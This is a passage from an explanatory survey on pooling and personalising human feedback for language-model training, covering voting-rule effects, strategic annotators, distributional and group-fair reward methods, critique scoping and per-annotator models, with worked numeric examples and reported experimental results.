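Pooling can also go wrong when people want different things and some of them care much more than others. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer 1 by 2 units of utility, and 40% prefer answer 2 by 6. If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, the pooled chance that answer 1 wins is

$$0.6 \times \text{sigmoid}(2) + 0.4 \times \text{sigmoid}(-6) = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.53$$

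The fitted reward therefore puts answer 1 ahead, by $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. But the average difference in utility is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.2$$

so answer 2 is better on average by 1.2 units. The reward gets the order wrong because the sigmoid flattens out. Someone who prefers an answer by 2 units already picks it 88% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 6 can't pick it more than 100% of the time. The extra 4 units barely show in the data.

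DPO can then amplify this small lead, just as it can amplify a slight preference for certain words. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the two answers start out equally probable, the model ends up giving answer 1 about 77% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

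More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because a population in which everyone prefers answer 1 by 0.12 would also produce a win rate of 0.53, and in that population answer 1 is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, pooled comparisons can't identify average utility, no matter how many the developer collects.

Pooled training discards the record of which choices came from the same person, which can help distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. If people compared the same two answers twice, choosing independently each time, 87% of the divided population would repeat their choice, compared with 50% of the uniform one. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences are distributed, given some further assumptions about their structure.

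The example treats units of utility as a measure of how much people care. But in the Bradley-Terry formula, preferring answer 2 by 6 units means only that a person picks it 99.8% of the time, so someone with a trivial but unwavering preference would look the same as someone who cared deeply. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the flattening isn't always a fault.

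### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled reward follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which voters rank the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. A candidate's total is therefore the number of rivals ranked below them, summed over all the ballots. The equivalent score for an answer is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen alternative.

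Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry reward ranks answers in exactly this order. Training changes an answer's reward until its predicted wins match its actual wins, so at the best fit

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

where $z$ is a randomly chosen answer. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from a fixed set of answers, and a separate adjustable score for each answer. Real reward models satisfy these assumptions only approximately.

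In a hypothetical example, people rank three summaries of the library notice: a short one, a long one, and a slightly clumsy copy of the long one. Everyone prefers the long summary to its copy. The 60% who like brevity rank the short one first, and the other 40% rank it last.

| | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against copy | Borda score | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
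| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| Copy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The long summary has the highest Borda score, although 60% of people prefer the short one. Its fitted reward is 0.31 higher than the short summary's, which predicts that it wins 58% of their comparisons instead of the actual 40%. The long summary scores well because Borda scoring favours broadly acceptable options, and nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that the method can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

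The winner changes to the short summary if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward, a step that looks like routine data cleaning. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority.

### More results from voting theory

Removing the clumsy copy from the example would also make the short summary win, by 60% to 40%. Language models often produce near-copies, so the pooled reward can depend on how many versions of an answer happened to be in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It requires a fixed measure of similarity and assumes that people are nearly indifferent between near-copies, which isn't true of these two summaries.

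A reward model trained on pooled feedback can even rank one answer above another when everyone prefers the second. This can't happen when every answer has its own adjustable score, but a real reward model calculates scores from features that answers share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents the proof for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. In the proof's example, six answers have two features each, and most voters' rankings push up the weight on the first feature. Everyone prefers one answer to a nearly identical one, but the preferred answer has slightly less of the first feature, so the fitted reward ranks it lower. Other weights would have ranked the two correctly, but fitting the other comparisons reduces the training loss more. The proof shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. For rewards of this kind, a modified Copeland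 rule avoids the problem.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much pooling can reduce average utility. It scales utilities to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that each person picks answer 1 over answer 2 with probability $\text{sigmoid}(\eta(u_1 - u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the answers' utilities to that person, and $\eta$, which is the same for everyone, sets how reliably people choose the answer with higher utility. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest.

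The 60/40 example fits this scale with $\eta = 6$. The majority gets a utility of 1/3 from answer 1, the minority gets 1 from answer 2, and each gets 0 from the other answer. Answer 1 then averages 0.2 and answer 2 averages 0.4, so choosing answer 1 loses half the achievable utility. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

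or about 3.0 for $\eta = 6$. For large $\eta$, the pooled reward's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. It can grow exponentially with $\eta$ once training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. Without fitting a reward, it looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival model. Among the three summaries, it would choose the short one, with or without the copy. If majorities preferred short to warm, warm to detailed, and detailed to short, each answer would lose to another, so it would mix all three. But Gölz and colleagues' guarantee concerns the worst case. In the 60/40 example, Nash learning would also choose answer 1, because its only information is the 53% win rate.

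### Why it can pay to exaggerate

People who know that their feedback is going into a Borda count can gain by misreporting it. In the vote on the three summaries, the long summary wins even though 60% of people like brevity. Suppose some of that 60% still rank the short summary first but falsely claim to prefer the clumsy copy to the long summary. Each false report lowers the long summary's score, and the short summary wins once slightly more than a third of those who like brevity misreport.

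*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that one strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make a pooled model almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the annotator overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that annotator, cares about. The paper also proves that any method that never rewards misreporting may, with $k$ annotators, achieve only $1/k$ of the best average utility. This follows from a classic theorem about elections, which implies that such a method must either obey a single annotator or choose between two options fixed in advance.

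Their own method leaves annotators a small incentive to misreport. It estimates each annotator's weights on the features of an answer and takes the median. Suppose three annotators put weights of 0, 1 and 3 on brevity. If the third claims a weight of 30, the mean rises from 1.3 to 10.3, but the median stays at 1. The guarantee assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the model can vary each feature independently. The method also requires a record of who gave each piece of feedback, even though everyone ends up with the same model.

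These theorems describe what annotators could do if they understood the training method and cared about the result. A contractor paid by the hour may have little reason to try, but users who want to change how a popular assistant discusses politics may have more reason.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

A shared model can take some account of disagreement without separate training for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and trains on

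$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns its input into a probability, much as the sigmoid does. An answer that divides people should get a large $\sigma$. A second version, the categorical one, predicts how likely each of several fixed utility levels is. The developer can then be cautious and judge an answer by the low end of its range.

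The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. For half of the data, raters picked the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. Pooling the halves hides which instruction each rater followed. The researchers then took prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving and checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

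| Reward model trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the caution, since without it both new versions preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The method also detected the hidden disagreement. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

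People made the choices, but their disagreement came from two sets of instructions, which is a cruder difference than the one between Ruth's and Owen's tastes. The researchers only scored existing answers and didn't train a chatbot on the new rewards. The method also doesn't recover information that the comparisons didn't contain. In the 60/40 example, many combinations of means and spreads would give a win rate of 0.53.

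### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, gives priority to whichever group the model serves worst. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own group and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Finally, it trains one language model to maximise the lowest group's expected reward:

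$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]$$

where $u$ is a group and $\pi$ is the language model, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting point.

If disliked answers count as 0 in the 60/40 example, this rule gives answer 2 a quarter of the time. The majority then gets an average utility of $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, and the minority gets $0.25 \times 6 = 1.5$. The overall average of 1.5 is higher than the 1.2 from always giving answer 1, but lower than the 2.4 from always giving answer 2.

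The result depends on where each group's zero lies, which the developer can't learn from comparisons. Moving one group's zero could change which group appears worst off, so the developer has to decide how to put the groups on a common scale.

Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with opposing preferences. With equal numbers in each group, a single pooled reward predicted 70.4% of one group's choices. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy on its choices fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model on behalf of each group. They repeated this for three pairs of groups, and the second group in each pair was the minority in the uneven data:

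| Win rate against the original model | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With one reward and a ten-to-one split, the minority preferred the original model in all three pairs, so training had made things worse for them. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from groups of equal size, which makes the middle row the fairest comparison, and its advantage in that row is between 1 and 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate could easily be off by 7 points.

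*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated raters: 20 who preferred concise answers, 20 who preferred detailed ones and 20 who preferred technical ones. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of their choices, while separate reward models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The paper attributes the pooled model's failure to a majority dominating minorities, but the simulated groups were equal in size. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so 46.9% suggests that the groups' opposing tastes cancelled out and the pooled model learned almost nothing. The experiment didn't use the reward models to train a language model, so it doesn't show whether a single language model could satisfy all three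 groups.

Sometimes no single answer can serve every group well, and a shared model does better if it responds differently to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to a model that sees which groups a user belongs to, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees had 1.28 times the average utility of ordinary Nash learning's choice, but only 1.08 times that of the new method's choice. The new method trains one model on everyone's comparisons, but each comparison must include the person's groups.

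## Can training keep a critic's judgement and drop the critic's habits?

Pooling leaves shared tastes in place, and it helps less when a few people supply much of the feedback. A company training a model for everyone can also choose whose critiques to collect, test the result on new people, and edit the critiques before training on them. Any of these steps can remove good judgement along with the habits. (Users who shape their own assistants mostly want their habits kept, but even they may not want a remark about one email to change every other answer.)

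### Capping each critic's share

A developer who recruits many critics can still end up with a model that reflects one of them. In a dataset that Geva and colleagues studied, one person had written 24% of the questions. If critic $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the feedback, and the critics' tastes are independent, those tastes cancel only as well as they would among

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

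critics who contributed equally. With 100 critics, one of whom supplies 24% while the others split the rest evenly, $n$ is about 16. Capping that person at 5% raises it to 86.

To apply the cap, the developer has to discard 20 of every 100 critiques, all by the most productive critic. If that critic is also the most careful, this is a real loss. Giving the critic's work less weight instead would have the same effect on $n$ and keep every correction, but those corrections would also count for less.

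There is little direct evidence for caps. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) fitted a shared model of preferences to only the less active half of the annotators in Community Alignment. But they left out the prolific annotators to save them for a test of personalisation, so the study doesn't show whether leaving them out improved the shared model.

Having several critics judge the same output shows which complaints recur, but it means fewer outputs get critiqued. At three minutes per critique, 150 hours of work produces 3,000 critiques, enough to cover 3,000 outputs once or 1,000 outputs three times. A sensible compromise might be to have several people critique a few hundred outputs and one person critique each of the rest. A complaint that only one critic made isn't necessarily a quirk, because the others may agree with it but have missed the problem or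 not bothered to mention it.

### Testing on new people

Testing on people whose feedback was left out of training helps a developer choose between versions of a model, though it doesn't remove any habits by itself. As in Geva and colleagues' experiments, training has to leave out everything from those people, or a model that has learned their habits will look accurate.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) predicted individuals' choices with a method that draws on what participants said about their own preferences. They had decided in advance how heavily the method should rely on these statements. When they instead tuned this setting on some participants and tested it on others, the best value for choices about moral dilemmas was nearly always lower than their original one.

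A few held-out people aren't enough for a reliable test. If a model's accuracy typically varies by 8 points from person to person, an average over five people has a standard error of about 3.6 points. That is larger than the 2.8-point gap between familiar and new contractors in the InstructGPT test.

The choice of test group also matters, because people without specialist knowledge may not prefer a model that has learned an expert's corrections. A developer who picks the version these testers like best could discard the one that learned most from the expert.

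### Turning feedback into readable criteria

Before training on feedback, a developer can try to find out what it rewards. Movva and colleagues' method does this for comparisons:

1. It turns both outputs into embeddings and subtracts one from the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, rewrites each difference using a few features from a list of 32. On average, four are active in any pair.
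3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the outputs, for example "uses emojis". Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the method drops descriptions that fail.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature affects people's choices.

The regression has the form

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

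where $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ output $A$ has, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_j$ is the feature's effect when length stays the same.

Across seven datasets, predictions based on the features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In 5,000 comparisons where people explained their choices in writing, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

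On LMArena, a public site where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere.

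Developers can misinterpret a criterion even when it is readable. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that annotators objected because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. Their politics are a less likely explanation, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A developer who blamed politics and deleted the criterion would have removed a reasonable judgement about relevance.

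When the data records who made each choice, the method can also estimate how much a feature's effect varies between people. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied the most. A majority of annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A developer could decide not to train a shared model on a criterion that people disagree about in this way.

The method is much less useful for recognising corrections. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method could probably detect Ruth's preference for brevity but would miss her point about the date.

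*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) compresses people's choices into written principles that a developer can inspect for bias. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI did. *AutoMetrics* (2025) starts from fewer than 100 human judgements, proposes criteria and weights them by regression.

### Letting people edit the criteria

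Wojtowicz and colleagues start from reasons instead of choices. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. For each dimension, the method finds a direction in the embeddings, and it learns people's preferences only along those directions.

In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, each making 20 choices. A model using ten named dimensions predicted their choices more accurately than one using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Compared with a stronger baseline, the ten directions along which the options vary most, the named dimensions did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films. Making the model readable therefore did not reduce its accuracy in these experiments.

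Some participants could also correct the model's inferences about them. For dilemmas, accuracy rose by another 4.5 points when they could accept or remove an inference, and by 2.3 points when they could change its strength. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but accepting or removing inferences didn't help (−0.7 points, which could be chance). Participants still clearly preferred the film profiles that included this feedback, although they were judging profiles made with the original settings, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. A critic's approval of a list of criteria is therefore weak evidence that the list accurately describes the critic's judgements.

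These participants edited models of themselves, but the developer of a shared model would have to decide whose edits to accept. Any consideration without a named dimension also drops out, whether it is a quirk or a subtle error. This loss could matter more for chatbots, because fifteen dimensions for chatbot answers, including conciseness and structure, captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14% to 17% in the other domains. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test the chatbot dimensions on people.

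Criteria also need updating. *iRULER* (2026), a study of rubrics that users define themselves, warns that people may change their criteria as they go.

### Limiting where a critique applies

A critique that is right for one request can be wrong for another. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns this too broadly also stops using emojis in messages to friends.

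Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 write requests to which the critique applies and similar-looking requests to which it doesn't. It adds unrelated requests from an existing dataset. The model answers all of them, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the critique. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar})$$

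The DPO term trains the model to favour the revised answers over the originals. The other two terms train it to keep giving its old answers to requests where nothing should change.

Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 critiques, half of them written by GPT-4. In the table, higher is better in the first column and lower is better in the second.

| Method | Followed the critique where it applied | Changed answers elsewhere |
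|---|---|---|
| Critique in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Imitating revised answers and unchanged ones | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on revised answers only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With C3PO, the model followed the critique somewhat less closely but made far fewer unwanted changes. But GPT-4 decided where each critique applied in both training and testing, so the scores measure how well the model learned GPT-4's idea of the critique's scope. If Ruth says "too long", GPT-4 has to guess whether she means library notices, all summaries or everything the model writes. If it guesses too narrowly, the model could fail to use a good correction such as "check dates against the source", which should apply almost everywhere.

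Models can also err in that direction without such training. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models did worse when they had to extend a user's stated preference to a new situation where similar reasons applied. Reminders of the preference helped several models considerably.

A critique may also apply only to certain people. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That feedback is useful to the user's own assistant, but it shouldn't change the recipes other people get. The researchers had a language model judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A human checked a sample of 165 verdicts, agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge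 the rest. The checker saw the model's reasoning, which may have made agreement more likely.

A filter like this has to accept or reject each comment as a whole, so given "too long, and the date is wrong", it can't keep the correction without also keeping the critic's taste for brevity. A developer would do better to split critiques into separate points before filtering them.

### Merging several critiques

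*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) splits up comments on AI agents that browse websites or play games. A language model divides each comment into points and links each point to something the agent did. Another model groups similar points, whether favourable or unfavourable, into general measures. For instance, "The agent responds quickly" and "it froze at the end" both go under speed.

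The researchers tried different numbers of measures and checked how many of the original points each set covered. A point counted as covered if an AI judge using the measures reached the same verdict as the person. The best sets covered 60% to 88% of points, depending on the task, so 12% to 40% of what people said was lost or changed. Coverage was less than 5 percentage points lower for comments that hadn't contributed to the measures.

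These experiments provide little evidence about disagreement between critics, because each recording of an agent had only one comment, and for most tasks five of the researchers wrote the comments. Suppose Ruth calls the library summary too long and Owen wants more about the residents. Merging their critiques could produce a request for "a concise summary that reflects residents' concerns", which sounds reasonable but doesn't specify how long the summary should be. If the developer averages their wishes instead, the model may learn a length that suits neither. Merging also hides their disagreement, which a developer would need to know about before deciding whose wish to follow.

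Stephan and colleagues trained a separate small set of weights on each of two critiques, then merged the sets by adding them together. Across ten pairs, the model followed both critiques about as well as it had followed each one alone. However, each critique applied only in certain contexts, so the two probably seldom conflicted in the same answer.

### What reviewers value

Academic peer review has long faced the same problem, since two reviewers may agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, so that one recommends acceptance and the other rejection. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studied 75,859 reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each reviewer scored a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, then gave an overall rating from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.

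Kitch and Shah used all the reviews to learn a function $f$ that predicts the overall rating from the three scores, assuming only that a higher score never lowers the rating. The contribution score accounted for 47% of the scores' predictive power. The function was far from a weighted sum. Raising one score by a point added about 1.2 to the overall rating of a paper that was strong in other respects, but only 0.4 to that of a weak one.

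For a review with scores $x$ and overall rating $y$, the reviewer's departure from the common weighting is

$$|f(x) - y|$$

The average was 0.9 points. Replacing every $y$ with $f(x)$ keeps the reviewer's judgement of each aspect and removes their personal weighting of the aspects. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, the replacement would change 16% of decisions.

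Not all of that comes from lasting differences between reviewers. Reviewers have to choose an even number, while $f(x)$ can take any value. If the values of $f(x)$ are spread evenly between the permitted ratings, rounding alone produces an average departure of 0.5, and random error adds to this. The replacement also leaves some habits in place, such as a reviewer's harshness about soundness.

Some departures are justified, too. As Kitch and Shah point out, a reviewer may have noticed something the three scores don't cover. A paper could be sound, clear and original but use patients' private records without permission. The reviewer would probably explain this in the written review, which the function ignores. Kitch and Shah suggest including the text of reviews in future work.

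Scoring written reviews has the same problem. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), evaluators rated reviews on understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness before giving an overall score, and they could also weigh these criteria differently from one another.

Some conferences have handled unusual reviews more cautiously. Their organisers alerted the people in charge of those papers, who could then watch the reviews more closely. A developer could likewise have someone read unusual critiques before discarding them.

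### A lone critic who is right

Agreement among critics is a poor test of a critique that takes expertise. Suppose an expert notices a certain kind of error 90% of the time, and two other critics each independently notice it 5% of the time. A rule that keeps only complaints made by at least two people would discard about 90% of the expert's correct complaints, because both other critics would miss the error that often ($0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90$).

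AI judges may miss the improvement that an expert's comment makes to an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took good answers to difficult questions and had a model insert an error into each, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account. They then had models improve the faulty answers with and without a comment explaining the fix. The larger of two models fixed 95.6% of errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. In 205 cases, only the answer written with the comment was correct. An AI judge preferred that answer just 54.6% of the time, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie.

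For feedback from real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 34% of the time. That figure is less reliable because the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

When the original answer and the faulty one differed in little besides the error, the same judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Even if all its failures had been among the 205 difficult cases, it would have been right in about three quarters of them. So the judge could usually recognise the error, but seems to have missed it when the answers also differed in other ways, especially in style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found other signs that the judge favoured stylistic changes.

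This suggests testing a lone critic's complaint by correcting only the disputed point and asking other people or a model to compare the two versions. They should also see the critic's reason. If Ruth alone noticed the wrong date, Owen and Ines would presumably accept her correction once she showed them the notice.

The developer doesn't need a vote on facts that can be checked. Tayal and colleagues describe systems that check critiques against search results or by running code. They note that this works only where a reliable check exists, and that a model can still misread why a test failed.

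Later outcomes can help when nobody can check a claim immediately. A programmer who was alone in calling some code unsafe gains credibility if it later fails in the way they predicted. But outcomes arrive slowly, and some never arrive. If the developer rewrites the code on the programmer's advice, nobody will find out whether the old version would have failed.

A critic's record can help when no one can yet confirm a correction. If 18 of 20 lone corrections by one critic have held up, the next one deserves a careful look. To keep such a record, the developer has to track who wrote each critique, which pooled training doesn't do. Tayal and colleagues also call for records of where feedback came from, mainly to protect models from manipulation. The developer should keep a separate record for each subject, because being right about dates doesn't make Ruth an authority on summary length.

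None of these checks would settle Owen's complaint that the summary was cold. A reader can confirm from the notice that residents objected to losing their Sunday library, but can't learn from it how much sympathy a summary should express.

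## How can a model keep feedback givers apart?

Ruth and Owen may never agree about how much sympathy a summary needs. A developer can keep both views by using per-person modelling, which records who gave each piece of feedback and fits something separate for each person. This can be a few numbers, a whole model, or something in between, such as the separate adapters (small sets of extra weights) in the CAPO experiments. When people share more of the model, each of them has to give less feedback, but it becomes harder to represent someone unlike the others.

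Most of these methods are for personal assistants, but the earliest came from researchers who wanted better shared classifiers and thought majority voting threw away too much information.

### Early models of annotators

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained BERT to detect hate speech in 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts, with about three labels for each. Instead of training on majority votes, Davani and colleagues predicted every annotator's label first and took the vote afterwards. In their best version, BERT turns a post $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, and each annotator $i$ has a separate output layer $W_i$:

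$$P_i(\text{label} \mid x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_i\,h(x)\big)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. All annotators' labels train $h$, but only annotator $i$'s labels train $W_i$. The researchers also tried a separate BERT for each annotator. The F1 scores in the table are out of 100.

| | F1 on the majority's label | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
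| One model, trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 minutes |
| Shared BERT, separate output layers | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |
| Separate BERT for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |

Training a separate model for each annotator took seven times as long and predicted the majority's label worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. Giving each annotator a separate output layer took almost no extra time. It also helped predict where people were likely to disagree, because the real labels tended to be split when the eighteen predicted labels were. Zhang and colleagues' pooled reward models could not be used to predict disagreement in this way.

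Even a separate output layer for each annotator needs a lot of data. On a set of Reddit posts that 82 people labelled for six emotions, the method beat majority voting for only two emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion as present, so their output layers had no positive examples of it to learn from. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the method beat majority voting for four emotions, though mostly by small margins. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids the shortage by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modelling each group. It reports better results than majority voting or one model per annotator.

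Another approach is to tell the model who is judging. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, add two vectors to the representation of a text:

$$E = E_{\text{text}} + \alpha_a E_a + \alpha_n E_n$$

The model learns a separate $E_a$ for each annotator. $E_n$ averages the vectors for the labels the annotator gave to other texts. The weights $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_n$ depend on the text, so a person's habits can matter more for some texts than for others. These additions increase the model's size by less than 1%.

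On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, the two vectors raised BERT's accuracy at predicting individual labels from 47.1% to 64.6%. Putting the annotator's ID before the text instead lowered accuracy to 39.2%, which fits the CAPO researchers' finding that a shared model made little use of IDs. $E_n$ alone reached 62.9%, though it records only how often someone used each label, not which texts they gave it to. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing who tends to answer "positive", a kind of leniency that cancels out when people compare texts instead of labeling them one at a time.

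The vectors didn't help with new people. When Deng and colleagues tested on annotators who weren't in the training set, the vectors lowered accuracy on the sentiment data from 43.9% to 37.9%. On four other datasets, the vectors made little difference or made results slightly worse.

### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict each annotator's judgement, a developer can choose whose judgements count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to toxic online comments. Its dataset had 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, so the model learned vectors for groups as well as individuals, using what annotators had said about their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The group vectors let the model use ratings from similar people, and the individual vectors represent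 how each annotator differs from them.

The developer then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating $\hat r_i(x)$, and takes the median of the juries' averages:

$$\text{verdict}(x) = \underset{\text{juries } J}{\text{median}} \;\; \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i \in J} \hat r_i(x)$$

If three juries average 1.2, 1.4 and 3.6, the verdict is the median, 1.4, so one jury with badly predicted members has little effect on it. The program can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse a verdict.

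Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people found in the dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard pooled model.

Jury learning models each person separately but gives all users the same verdict. If it were applied to summaries, a developer could fill two of twelve jury seats with a model of Ruth's taste, and anyone could see that share. Ruth would still get the summary that the jury as a whole preferred.

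### A mix of shared vectors

Personalized RLHF, or P-RLHF, makes the language model itself respond differently to different people. A language model processes a prompt as a series of vectors, one per token. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, put a few extra vectors in front, which act like an instruction but don't correspond to any words. In one version of the method, the extra vectors for user $i$ are a weighted mix:

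$$e_i = V w_i$$

$V$ contains $K$ sets of vectors that all users share, and $w_i$ contains this user's $K$ weights. If one set produced short answers and another produced formal ones, Ruth might have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Sharing these sets saves space because with $K = 10$ each person needs only ten weights, instead of the 40,960 numbers in ten separate vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

Training uses every comparison twice:

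$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(e_i) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(e_0)$$

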